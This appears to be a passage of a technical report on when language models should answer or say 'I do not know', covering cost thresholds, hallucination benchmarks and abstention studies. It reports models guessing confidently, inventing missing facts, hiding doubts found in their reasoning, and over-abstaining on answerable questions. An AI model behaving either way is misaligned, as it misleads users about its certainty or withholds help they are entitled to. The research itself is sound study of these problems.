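When both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the rule needs only one threshold. The model gives the more probable of its two answers if that answer's probability is above t = 1 − c/a. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits this kind of rule to Chow, who published it in 1970 for pattern recognition systems that could reject a case instead of classifying it.

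Chow's rule, which is to answer only when the chance of being right is above a fixed threshold, gives the lowest possible error rate for any given share of declined questions. Suppose a system answers a question it has a 60% chance of getting right and declines one it has an 80% chance of getting right. If it swapped the two, it would answer the same number of questions and make 0.2 fewer errors on average. Under a single threshold, no swap can reduce errors this way, because every question the system answers has at least as high a chance of being right as any it declines.

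The threshold determines the trade-off between coverage and errors. Moon traces the practice of comparing systems at equal coverage to later work on selective classification, including a 2010 paper by El-Yaniv and Wiener. Researchers usually plot this trade-off as a risk-coverage curve, where risk is the error rate among the questions the system answers.

Suppose a model has 100 yes-or-no questions in five groups of 20. Its chance of being right is 95% in the first group, then 90%, 80%, 70% and 55% in the others, and its confidence matches those figures. The developer lets it answer only the first group, then adds the others one at a time. Each mistake carries a penalty of 10 and each abstention a penalty of 2.5, so the confidence threshold for answering is 75%.

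| Lowest confidence answered | Coverage | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (abstains on everything) | 0% | 0 | none | 250 |
| 95% | 20% | 1 | 5.0% | 210 |
| 90% | 40% | 3 | 7.5% | 180 |
| 80% | 60% | 7 | 11.7% | 170 |
| 70% | 80% | 13 | 16.3% | 180 |
| 55% | 100% | 22 | 22.0% | 220 |

The error rate rises from 5% to 22% as coverage increases. The best level of coverage also depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a declined one. Here it is 60%, where the model answers the three groups above the 75% threshold and declines the other two.

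The 25% error threshold applies to each answer, not to the average. At full coverage the model is wrong 22% of the time, so a developer who looked only at the average might let it answer everything. But the last 20 answers are wrong 45% of the time. Answering them adds 90 to the total penalty, while abstaining would add 50.

The shape of the curve depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If the confidence scores were random, the error rate would stay at about 22% however many questions the model declined. In Mariya's medical exam results for Qwen, in the previous section, the error rate was much lower at 20% coverage than at 100%. A risk-coverage curve counts every error equally, but two systems with the same error rate could differ greatly in how many floods they miss. For the evacuation question, a developer should plot expected cost instead.

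### Why accuracy rewards a guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that models keep stating falsehoods partly because the usual tests reward it. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including "I do not know". Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under that scoring, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

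When answers are graded on accuracy alone, some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining. At least one of the finitely many possible answers is correct, so at least one has a nonzero chance of being correct. Giving that answer scores, on average, its chance of being correct, while abstaining scores zero. On a yes-or-no question, the better guess scores at least half a point on average. The cost rule gives the same result. Abstaining is never best when c exceeds ab/(a + b), and accuracy sets a, b and c all to 1, so c is above the threshold of one half.

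Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests and found that nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a grader scores each reply out of 10. Under its instructions, the grader could give "I don't know" a 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, and an otherwise fair answer with factual errors a 5 or 6.

They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, the set of difficult factual questions.

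| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 43% | 21% |

o4-mini had higher overall accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it was wrong on more than three quarters of the questions. When the prompt said that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini stopped abstaining and its accuracy rose by 5.8 points to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. Its share of wrong answers rose by 55.9 points, so only about 9% of the extra answers were right. GPT-5-mini had been declining mostly questions that it would have got wrong, but abstaining still lowered its accuracy.

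More knowledge would reduce the number of questions for which "I do not know" is the right answer, but not eliminate them. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has had only its first stage of training can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This result assumes that the facts follow no pattern, so it doesn't carry over directly to drug interactions, which a model can sometimes infer from similar drugs. But it suggests that a model is more likely to need "I do not know" for a rare pair of drugs than for warfarin and ibuprofen. Some questions also have no answer that anyone could find.

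The proof about scoring applies to a test-taker that maximizes its score. It is less certain how far the proof explains the behavior of real models. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use these scores to choose training data, methods and finished models, so the reward for guessing affects the whole process. That is plausible, but they did not measure how much guessing it causes. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its abstentions lowered its accuracy on SimpleQA, which is some evidence that the pressure is not overwhelming.

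### Taking marks off for wrong answers

A test can make abstaining worthwhile by deducting points for mistakes. Let a correct answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. A model with a probability q of being right earns q − (1 − q)L on average if it answers. This is above zero when q is above L/(1 + L). To make t the threshold, the tester therefore sets

$$L = \frac{t}{1 - t}$$

A confidence threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, 75% needs 3, and 90% needs 9. The penalty rises steeply near certainty, reaching 99 points for a threshold of 99%. Kalai and colleagues point out that a tester can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a mistake, and t for an abstention, where t is the threshold. If "I do not know" earns 0.75 points, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75%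 likely to be right.

Exams for people have used both methods, usually with much lower thresholds. Until 2016, the SAT, a US college entrance test, deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. The threshold was 0.25/1.25, or 20%, which is the chance that a blind guess is right. NEET, India's entrance exam for medical schools, gives four marks for a correct answer and deducts one for a wrong one. That threshold is also 20%, but the questions have four options, so a blind guess gains a quarter of a mark on average. The AMC 12, a US mathematics contest, gives 6 points for a correct answer, 1.5 for a blank and none for a mistake. A student should answer only if at least 25% sure, so a blind guess among the five options scores less on average than a blank.

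These penalties discourage blind guessing and don't have to reflect any harm from a wrong answer. They would be far too weak for a yes-or-no question, where a blind guess is right half the time. Even a penalty of 1, which Kalai and colleagues describe as a recent "net score" for language models, makes abstaining at best as good as guessing, because the more probable of two answers always has at least a 50% chance of being right. A developer who wants to test whether a model uses "I do not know" sensibly on single-word yes-or-no questions therefore needs a penalty above 1.

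The evacuation example needs a different penalty for each mistake. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0, a wrong "Yes" must lose 1.5 points and a wrong "No" must lose 24 to produce the thresholds of 60% for "Yes" and 96% for "No".

### A test on four leading models

Testers usually don't tell language models how mistakes are penalized and only apply the penalty afterwards, so the models can't adjust their answers as students can in an exam. Kalai and colleagues propose putting the scoring rule in the prompt, which they call an open rubric. In February 2026, they tested this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA.

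The experiment tested which kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a method that reduces false answers. The method was a consistency check in which the model answered each question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. It kept the first answer if they did and abstained if they didn't. The table compares ordinary accuracy, with no rule in the prompt, to a score that deducted one point for each mistake. For that score, the prompt stated an equivalent rule that gave half a point for abstaining.

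| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Penalty score | Penalty score with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected it, but it raised all four penalty scores. Judging from the published scores for GPT-5 with no rule in the prompt, the check cut wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14% and lowered accuracy by seven points.

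This result depends more on the penalty than on telling the models about it. When Kalai and colleagues applied the same penalty without mentioning it in the prompt, the check still raised every model's score, with GPT-5's rising from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the penalty in the prompt also helped, because the models could adapt to it. Even without the check, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

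When the prompt told the models that mistakes carried no penalty, the check raised accuracy by one or two points. This result is weaker than it seems, because the models were then using the check to pick the better of their two answers instead of abstaining when the answers disagreed.

The test also included thresholds of 75% and 90%. As the stated threshold rose, the models abstained more in all cases but one, Kalai and colleagues report, but not by enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at both thresholds, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them. Moon gives a formula that helps interpret this, for the version of the scoring in which abstaining earns t:

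$$\text{gain over always abstaining} = \text{coverage} \times (\text{accuracy on answered questions} - t)$$

A negative score at the 75% threshold therefore means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were correct.

SimpleQA asks for names, dates and similar facts, so the results may not hold for yes-or-no questions. Kalai and colleagues used each model's default settings and warn against treating the scores as a controlled comparison between companies. The check also requires two answers and a judgment for every question, which makes it expensive for a program that uses short answers to save money.

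### What the rule takes for granted

The cost rule works only if the probability is roughly right. Suppose the model in the evacuation example gives "Yes" a probability of 0.01. Under the rule, it should answer "No", at an expected cost of 1. If the model is as overconfident as the assistant that needed a temperature of 2.5 in the previous section, the corrected probability is about 0.14. "No" would then have an expected cost of 14, so the model should have abstained at a cost of 4. Overconfidence is most harmful when one mistake is very serious, because the model should give the answer that risks it only when nearly certain.

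According to Moon, a model can follow a stated threshold only if it can abstain, has a usable estimate of its probability of being correct, and compares that estimate with the threshold. The single-word format with "I do not know" provides only the option to abstain. Applying the threshold outside the model, to corrected confidence scores, doesn't always work better. When Moon fitted the correction for small open models on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, a 75% threshold worked less well than telling the models to reply with an answer or "I abstain".

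Chow's guarantee also requires the true probabilities. If the estimates contain errors, a single threshold may not give the fewest mistakes for a given coverage. Separate thresholds for "Yes" and "No" can then do better, even when both kinds of mistake are equally bad. This can happen, for example, if the model is overconfident only when it answers "No".

The rule also needs costs, but only their ratios matter, so doubling a, b and c leaves both thresholds unchanged. A modest error in one cost, however, can change the advice considerably. If consulting the forecaster costs 2 instead of 4, the model should say "Yes" only above 0.80 and "No" only below 0.02. If it costs 8, the thresholds are 0.20 and 0.08, and the model should immediately answer "Yes" in most of the cases it would have referred at a cost of 4.

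Agreeing on such numbers is hard because they depend on the situation and on who bears the harm. Kalai and colleagues note that a false answer about an elevator's capacity is more serious than an invented meaning for an acronym, and that overestimating the capacity is worse than many other mistakes. They also note that OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but give no numbers. Any threshold between 0 and 100% is consistent with that ranking.

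The cost of abstaining is especially easy to misjudge because it depends on what the person does next. In a hospital, "I do not know" may bring a doctor within minutes. A patient alone at home might read the same answer and go back to bed, in which case abstaining has the same expected cost as answering "No". With a 30% chance of an emergency and the costs used above, that expected cost is 30, compared with 7 for telling the patient to go to hospital. "I do not know" is therefore the right answer only in the hospital, even though the model has the same information in both cases.

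Uncertainty about the answer can also come from the question. Wen and colleagues observe that it is difficult for a confidence level to express whether a question is answerable at all. If the warfarin question omits the dose, the model might give "Yes" a probability of 0.5. Under the rule, it should then abstain. Asking for the dose would probably take less effort than passing the case to a pharmacist, but the single-word format doesn't allow the model to ask.

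Users rarely state a confidence threshold in real prompts, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. The instruction "Answer only Yes, No or I do not know" gives the model no information about how harmful a wrong Yes, a wrong No or an "I do not know" would be. The model may still infer from the subject that a mistake would be serious, but otherwise whether it abstains depends on its training, which may suit trivia questions better than decisions about whether to evacuate.

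## Do models choose "I do not know" on the right questions?

Models often choose "I do not know" on questions they would otherwise get wrong, but they also choose it on some questions they would get right, and they still answer many others wrong. In one set of tests on logic puzzles, adding an "Unknown" option removed about 70% of wrong answers and 25% of right ones. On medical exam questions, the same models almost never chose "Unknown", although one of them got a sixth of those questions wrong. The leading models of late 2026 differ widely in how often they guess at facts they don't know.

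### Adding "Unknown" to true-or-false questions

In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that models often abstain because the prompt offers the option, even when they could answer. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on 1,000 logic questions. Half came from FLD, a set of artificial puzzles in formal logic, and half from FOLIO, which uses more natural language. Each question gave facts that settled whether a stated conclusion was true or false. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, so the results can't be due to a ban on explanation.

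The models were right 79.3% of the time on average when they could answer only "True" or "False". When the prompt also offered "Unknown", they chose it on 34.5% of the questions, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points. Moving "Unknown" within the list or replacing the words with the letters A, B and C made little difference.

Ling and colleagues added "Unknown" as a fifth option to four-choice questions about science, medicine, academic subjects and logic. This had almost no effect, lowering accuracy by 1.2 points on average. No model abstained on more than 7.4% of the questions in any set.

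They then replaced "Unknown" in the true-or-false questions with an unrelated word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean". The models chose the unrelated word almost as often as "Unknown", and the rates differed by at most 6.2 points. One reply described "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty".

Finally, Ling and colleagues required the models to answer "True" or "False" to the questions they had declined. The models were right on about 66% of them, when guessing would give 50%. The researchers call this pattern "abstention inflation" and conclude that models learn to imitate the look of abstention instead of expressing real uncertainty.

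The results may not match what customers of these three models would see. According to a note in the paper, a partner company supplied access to the models, which performed very differently from the public versions.

### Counting the errors that "Unknown" prevented

Every abstention counts as an error in the 19.8-point drop. Whether the option helped depends on how it changed the number of wrong answers, which can be calculated from the published figures. For DeepSeek on FLD, right answers fell from 78.4% to 53.0% of questions, but wrong answers fell from 21.6% to 4.6%. With the option, the model answered 57.6% of the questions and got 92% of those right.

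Under the scoring rule in the previous section, a wrong answer loses L points for every point that a right one earns. Let C₀ and W₀ be the shares of right and wrong answers without the option, and C₁ and W₁ the shares with it. The option raises the total score when L is above

$$L^* = \frac{C_0 - C_1}{W_0 - W_1}$$

For DeepSeek on FLD, this is 25.4/17.0, or about 1.5. The table gives the same calculation for each model and set.

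| Model and set | Right without "Unknown" | Right with "Unknown" | Abstained | Accuracy on answered questions | Break-even penalty L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 92.0% | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% | 93.5% | 1.5 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% | 88.1% | 1.4 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% | 93.6% | 1.3 |
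| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% | 75.8% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% | 92.5% | 1.2 |

A penalty of 1.5 corresponds to a confidence threshold of 60%, but many serious decisions call for a much higher threshold. At a penalty of 3, which corresponds to 75%, DeepSeek would score 39 points per 100 FLD questions with the option to say "I do not know" and 14 without it.

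The models were also much better than chance at choosing which questions to decline. If DeepSeek had declined FLD questions at random, its accuracy on the rest would have stayed at about 78%, and the option would have raised its score only at penalties above 3.6. GPT-5.4-nano chose less well on FLD. It declined more than two thirds of the questions and still got a quarter of its remaining answers wrong.

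Across all six rows, the models declined 34.5% of questions, which lowered their accuracy by 19.8 points. Assuming the option to say "I do not know" changed nothing else, they would have got about 57% of the declined questions right if they had answered them. They got 91% right on the questions they still answered, and random guessing would get 50%.

This is lower than the 66% that Ling and colleagues measured, probably because they gave the models extra help in a follow-up message. They told the models to "pay more attention and avoid mistakes" and said that reasoning could settle the question. The models had a second attempt, with their earlier reasoning in view and a strong hint that "Unknown" was wrong.

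Ling and colleagues use the 66% accuracy to estimate how many of the declined questions the models knew the answers to. They assume that a model knows the answer to a share k of these questions and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is then k + (1 − k)/2, which equals 0.66 when k = 0.32. They call 32% a lower bound. But a model with a 66% chance of being right on every declined question would have the same accuracy without being sure of any answer. If a mistake were serious enough to require 75% confidence, that model should decline all of these questions.

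These questions also favored the forced choice because they all had definite answers. On another 600 questions, which the facts did not settle, the models chose "Unknown" 85.1% of the time. Without that option, every answer to those questions would be wrong. Together, the two results mean that the option raises even plain accuracy once more than about 19% of the questions are unsettled. The option can also reduce the lean towards "No", as Song and colleagues found.

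### An answer about the facts or about the model

When Ling and colleagues added "Unknown" as an option in the logic questions, they also changed the instruction to ask whether the conclusion was "logically true, false, or undetermined given the facts". Choosing "Unknown" was therefore a claim that the facts didn't settle the question, and that claim could be wrong like any other answer. "I do not know" describes the model's own knowledge, so it can be appropriate even when the facts do settle the question.

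The evidence from the random words is weaker because the instruction still named three possible results, true, false and undetermined, when the permitted labels were "True", "False" and "Cerulean". A careful reader would match "Cerulean" to "undetermined". To test whether models choose any spare option, a researcher would also have to remove "undetermined" from the instruction.

It also offers another explanation for how the models described their own abstentions. When Ling and colleagues asked whether a question had been too difficult or had lacked the information for any answer, the models chose missing information 94.6–100% of the time. The researchers see this as a failure of self-knowledge, because the models could answer many of the same questions when forced. But a model that has just judged the facts insufficient would naturally repeat that judgment. It would have made a mistake in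 logic rather than misreported its confidence.

One published example shows the difficulty. The facts are that Jack is either an employee or a wage earner, that all employees are wage earners, that all wage earners are human, and that Jack is "either a human or a phone". The conclusion is that Jack is a thing and an iPhone. The correct label is "False", but this assumes that "either... or" rules out both, so that Jack, who must be human, can't be a phone. If he could be both, the facts don't determine whether the conclusion is true.

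GPT-5.4-nano reasoned that nothing in the facts required Jack to be an iPhone, then answered "Uncertain", the word that replaced "Unknown" for FOLIO. Ling and colleagues say this reasoning reached the correct answer, "False", before the model overrode it. But showing that a conclusion doesn't follow doesn't show that it is false. The model's answer matched its reasoning, so any mistake was in the reasoning.

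Their wider evidence for an override is also weak. They used a separate classifier to identify the conclusion of each piece of written reasoning. On the questions the models declined, it classified 40.6% of the reasoning as pointing to the right answer and 37.4% as pointing to the wrong one. They accept in the appendix that this is indistinguishable from an even split.

A bare "I do not know" in reply to the warfarin question is ambiguous in the same way. With two labels, such as "not enough information" and "I do not know", a pharmacist would know whether to look up a missing dose or judge the case. Models may not use the labels reliably, so the developer would have to test whether they do.

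### Does the option make models stop trying?

Another example from Ling and colleagues supports their view more strongly. In an FLD puzzle, the statement to be judged, "Kendra is presidential", follows from the facts in several steps. Without the "Unknown" option, GPT-5.4-nano worked through all the steps and answered "True". With the option, it looked for a fact that stated the last step directly, didn't find one, and answered "Unknown", although it could have derived that step from the other facts. Offering the "Unknown" option may therefore make a model search less thoroughly.

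Survey researchers have debated a similar effect in people. Some expected a "no opinion" option to keep people who had no view from inventing one. Others suspected it let people avoid the effort of working out a view they did have. Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, compared these explanations using nine experiments in three household surveys. People with less education and people who put little effort into the survey were more likely to choose the option, and more people chose it on later questions. Leaving it out did not make people's stated opinions less consistent over time. Krosnick and colleagues concluded that the option may hide real opinions without improving the data.

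The models resemble those respondents in that they abstained more often on puzzles that needed more steps. But without the option to abstain, the models gave extra answers that were right perhaps 57–66% of the time, compared with 91% for the answers they gave when they could abstain. Opinion surveys also have no correct answers, so a poorly considered opinion doesn't cause the kind of harm that a wrong answer about a drug can. The survey findings are a reason to check whether abstentions hide usable answers, but they don't justify removing the option from a prescription checker.

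Training seems to affect how strongly models respond to the option to say "I do not know." Ling and colleagues tested three versions of a small open model, Olmo 3 7B, with a prompt that required a true single-word answer: "Answer with exactly one word: PROVED, DISPROVED, or UNKNOWN." They compared it with a prompt that offered only the first two words. Adding "UNKNOWN" raised the model's internal score for that word, mostly in the last eight of its 33 layers. The rise was about three times as large in a version trained on example instructions and replies as in the base model. Some rise is expected in any model because only one prompt contains the word, but the difference between versions suggests that training on examples adds to the effect.

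In the Gemma family, this kind of training made the two smallest models abstain more but made little difference in the two largest. Larger models may therefore abstain on fewer answerable questions. Ling and colleagues did not test the strongest models of 2026.

### Medical questions that models should have declined

Ling and colleagues found the opposite problem in medicine. They gave the models 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a dataset drawn from medical licensing exams, and added "Unknown" as a fifth option.

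| Model | Wrong without "Unknown" | Wrong with "Unknown" | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5.8% | 6.8% | 0.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 4.7% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 17.2% | 17.6% | 2.5% |

The option to say "I do not know" did not reduce errors overall. The small increases in errors amount to between two and nine questions per model and may be due to chance. On LogiQA, a set of multiple-choice logic questions, GPT-5.4-nano was right only about half the time but said "I do not know" on 5.6% of questions.

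These models therefore seem to choose "Unknown" when it could plausibly be the correct answer, and much less often when they are just likely to be wrong. A multiple-choice exam implies that one of the listed answers is correct, whereas including "undetermined" in a logic puzzle's instruction suggests that there may be no answer. A developer who adds an "I do not know" option to a medical question can't assume that the model will choose it when it would otherwise answer wrongly.

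### Answering questions that have no answer

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, studied this failure on a much larger scale. They combined 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 questions that models should decline to answer definitively. Some had no known answer or rested on a false assumption. Others lacked necessary information. For example, "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" omits the dog's weight. They also made new questions by deleting the background from mathematics and science problems, leaving only the final question.

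For each model, they measured how often it abstained on these questions. Abstaining included asking for clarification, expressing uncertainty and pointing out a false assumption. A small language model judged whether each reply abstained, and it agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample.

Models' success at abstaining ranged from near-perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to near zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Larger models were hardly better at it, although they usually score higher on ordinary tests. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well on average.

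Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary assistants they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and did worse at abstaining even in mathematics and science, the subjects they were trained for. They often invented the missing information and calculated an answer from it. Allowing one of these models up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning instead of 512 improved its accuracy but not its abstention, which got worse on one set of questions. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

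The reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally recognize whether a problem can be solved but fail to abstain. With a single-word format and hidden reasoning, a user would see the confident answer and none of the doubts. A developer who can read the reasoning could check it for doubts, but Kirichenko and colleagues found that counting doubts as abstentions also flagged more questions the model should have answered.

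The researchers suspect that the training rewards are partly responsible. In Tülu 3, an open series whose models can be tested after each stage of training, abstention got worse after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that scoring by accuracy encourages guessing. Abstention on questions with missing information had already fallen sharply in an earlier stage, when the model learned from example replies, perhaps because few of the examples had information missing.

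Both kinds of model did better with a system prompt (a standing instruction from the developer) that described situations in which they should not give a definite answer. They abstained more often, and the share of abstentions that were unnecessary did not increase significantly. This suggests that developers should explain when "I do not know" is appropriate instead of only listing it as an option.

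The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better. Most importantly for the single-word format, the standard test did not list "Unknown" as an option for each question. Ling and colleagues did list it, and their models chose it on 85% of the unsettled logic questions. The questions and models differ too much for a direct comparison, but listing the option probably makes it easier for a model to abstain when it detects that a question has no answer.

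### How often do the leading models of 2026 guess?

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a factual test with a prompt close to the single-word format. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 difficult questions in fields including health, law and business. The answers are short, such as a name, a date or a number, and models can't search for them. In the prompt, the company asks for "JUST the answer (no explanation)" and tells models that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong.

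The company reports what it calls a hallucination rate, which is the share of questions a model answers wrongly among all those it doesn't get right. With C correct answers, W wrong ones and N questions, it is

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{W}{N - C}$$

A rate of 60% means that the model gives wrong answers to 60% of the questions it doesn't get right, which include those it declines and those it answers partly correctly. It doesn't mean that 60% of the model's answers are wrong.

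In autumn 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for a newer version of the test. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Fable 5.2, had a still higher rate. It answered 68% of questions correctly and had a net score of 46 (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones), so it was wrong on about 22% of all questions, or about 69% of the 32% it did not answer correctly.

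Fable 5.1 also had the highest accuracy on the test, so the choice between it and a more cautious model depends on how serious mistakes would be. The other figures in this comparison follow from Carbon's net score of 54 and its 11% rate.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |

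Carbon's shares add up to 101% because of rounding. Excluding partly correct answers, about 76% of Fable's answers and 93% of Carbon's were right. If a wrong answer loses as much as a right answer gains, Carbon leads by eight points. If it loses three times as much, Carbon scores about 45 and Fable about 2. Fable scores higher only if a wrong answer loses less than about half of what a right answer gains.

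A low rate doesn't prove that a model declines the right questions. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong, a rate of 100%. If it declined half of them at random, it would get about 30 right and 20 wrong, and the rate would fall to 29% (20 wrong out of 70 wrong or declined). Its answers would be no more reliable, because 60% would still be right. Argon's 4% shows that it rarely gives a wrong answer, but judging how many useful answers it withholds also requires its accuracy. Forcing it to answer the questions it declined, as Ling and colleagues did with their models, would show how many it could have got right.

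Models that know more are not always better at judging when to answer. In the original test, GPT-5 was right on 39% of questions and had a hallucination rate of 81%. The smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku was right on only 16%, but its hallucination rate was 26%. Only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, so a program that declined every question, scoring zero, would have come fourth. The best score rose from 4.8 in the original test to 54 by autumn 2026, even though the company had removed questions that had become too easy.

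Developers now have some incentive to reduce guessing, because Artificial Analysis includes this test in its general ranking of models. The company's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's gains in the ranking partly to fewer hallucinations. Most of the tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed did not reward models for guessing less.

The average can still be a poor guide to performance in one profession. In the original test, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law and Grok 4 the best in health. A hospital would have to compare models on medical questions, preferably in the format its own program uses.

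### Treating a changed answer as doubt

A developer can also use the "I do not know" option to detect doubt when the model doesn't choose that option. *Second Guess* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) asks each multiple-choice question twice, first with the original four options and then with "I don't know" added at a random position. The method keeps the model's answer if it is the same both times. If the answer changes, even from one original option to another, the method records an abstention.

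For the warfarin question, a program would first allow only "Yes" or "No", then ask again with "I do not know" as a third choice. It would send the prescription to a pharmacist if the model changed from "Yes" to "No", or from either answer to "I do not know". The method needs no token probabilities, so it also works with models whose providers hide them.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal tested four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions, without visible reasoning. The models originally got about 40% of the questions wrong. Offering "I don't know" reduced this only to 38%, because the models rarely chose it. The two-prompt method reduced it to 20%, and average accuracy on answered questions rose from 59.8% to 68.4%. For every 100 questions, the method removed about 20 wrong answers and about nine right ones. It therefore raises the total score whenever the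 penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half the credit for a right one.

Nearly all the benefit came from unstable answers. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the academic test MMLU, a Qwen model changed two of its wrong answers to "I don't know" and 21 to another ordinary option. The model's uncertainty affected its answers but seldom led it to abstain.

Moving the other options, rather than adding "I don't know", may have caused the changes. Inserting the new option at a random position shifts some of the others, and small models can change their answers when options move. The study did not compare the method with a second prompt that only moved the original options. If that prompt worked equally well, a developer wouldn't need the "I don't know" option to detect doubt.

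The benefit was smaller for models that were already accurate. A Qwen model that was right about 85% of the time on everyday-knowledge questions gained nothing. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal acknowledge that the results may not apply to the largest models or to models that reason before answering.

This method also works less well on yes-or-no questions than on questions with four options. A model that guesses independently each time and never chooses "I do not know" will repeat its guess a quarter of the time with four options and half the time with two, so the method would miss half of the guesses on yes-or-no questions. It would also miss a firm false belief, as would the earlier test that pairs a question with its opposite. It can't reveal a model that says "No" to everything, which the earlier test can.

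## Do models abstain more when mistakes cost more?

Models abstain far more often when a prompt lists abstention as an option, but in most tests, raising the penalty for mistakes in the prompt barely changes how often they abstain. A developer who adds "Answer only if you are 90% sure" to a single-word prompt therefore can't assume that the model will apply that threshold. Applying the threshold outside the model usually works better, provided that the developer has corrected the model's confidence on similar questions. Training can also make a model abstain more, though some models trained this way stopped answering altogether.

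### One added line and a higher threshold

Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on short factual questions. Each prompt stated a rule such as "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%" and gave 0.75 points for an abstention, so answering had a higher expected score only when the chance of being correct was above the threshold. On 500 of the 1,000 questions, Moon also tested prompts with the added line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." This is close to the single-word format because it limits the reply and gives the model a way to decline.

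At a threshold of 75%, the line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Moon then kept the line and raised the threshold from 50% to 90%, which lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, so the models answered more questions when the rule required more certainty.

Other changes of wording also mattered more than the threshold did.

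| Prompt | Average abstention |
|---|---|
| 75% rule | 20% |
| 75% rule, with a request to keep the reply to a few words | 9% |
| 75% rule, written as a 3-point penalty for mistakes | 24% |
| 75% rule, in two paraphrases | 35% and 10% |
| No threshold, only permission to say "I don't know" | 55% |
| No threshold, with the "I abstain" line | 54% |
| 75% rule, with the "I abstain" line | 91% |

Asking for a few words lowered abstention, so brevity alone can't explain the jump to 91%. Giving the model an explicit way to abstain is a more likely cause, although the added line also restricted the reply.

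With the line in place, the models could not abstain much more, since they already declined 93% of the questions at a 50% threshold. But Moon found that raising the threshold also had little effect on four other models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, that could have declined many more. With the line, these models declined between 38% and 66% of the questions, and the higher threshold raised this by at most 3.4 percentage points.

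Declining 93% of the questions was also too cautious for a 50% threshold. Moon took each model's P(True), the probability it gives to its own answer being true, and corrected it using known results. The models were right 71% of the time on the 46% of questions that the corrected scores picked out, so a model that used these scores would have answered those questions.

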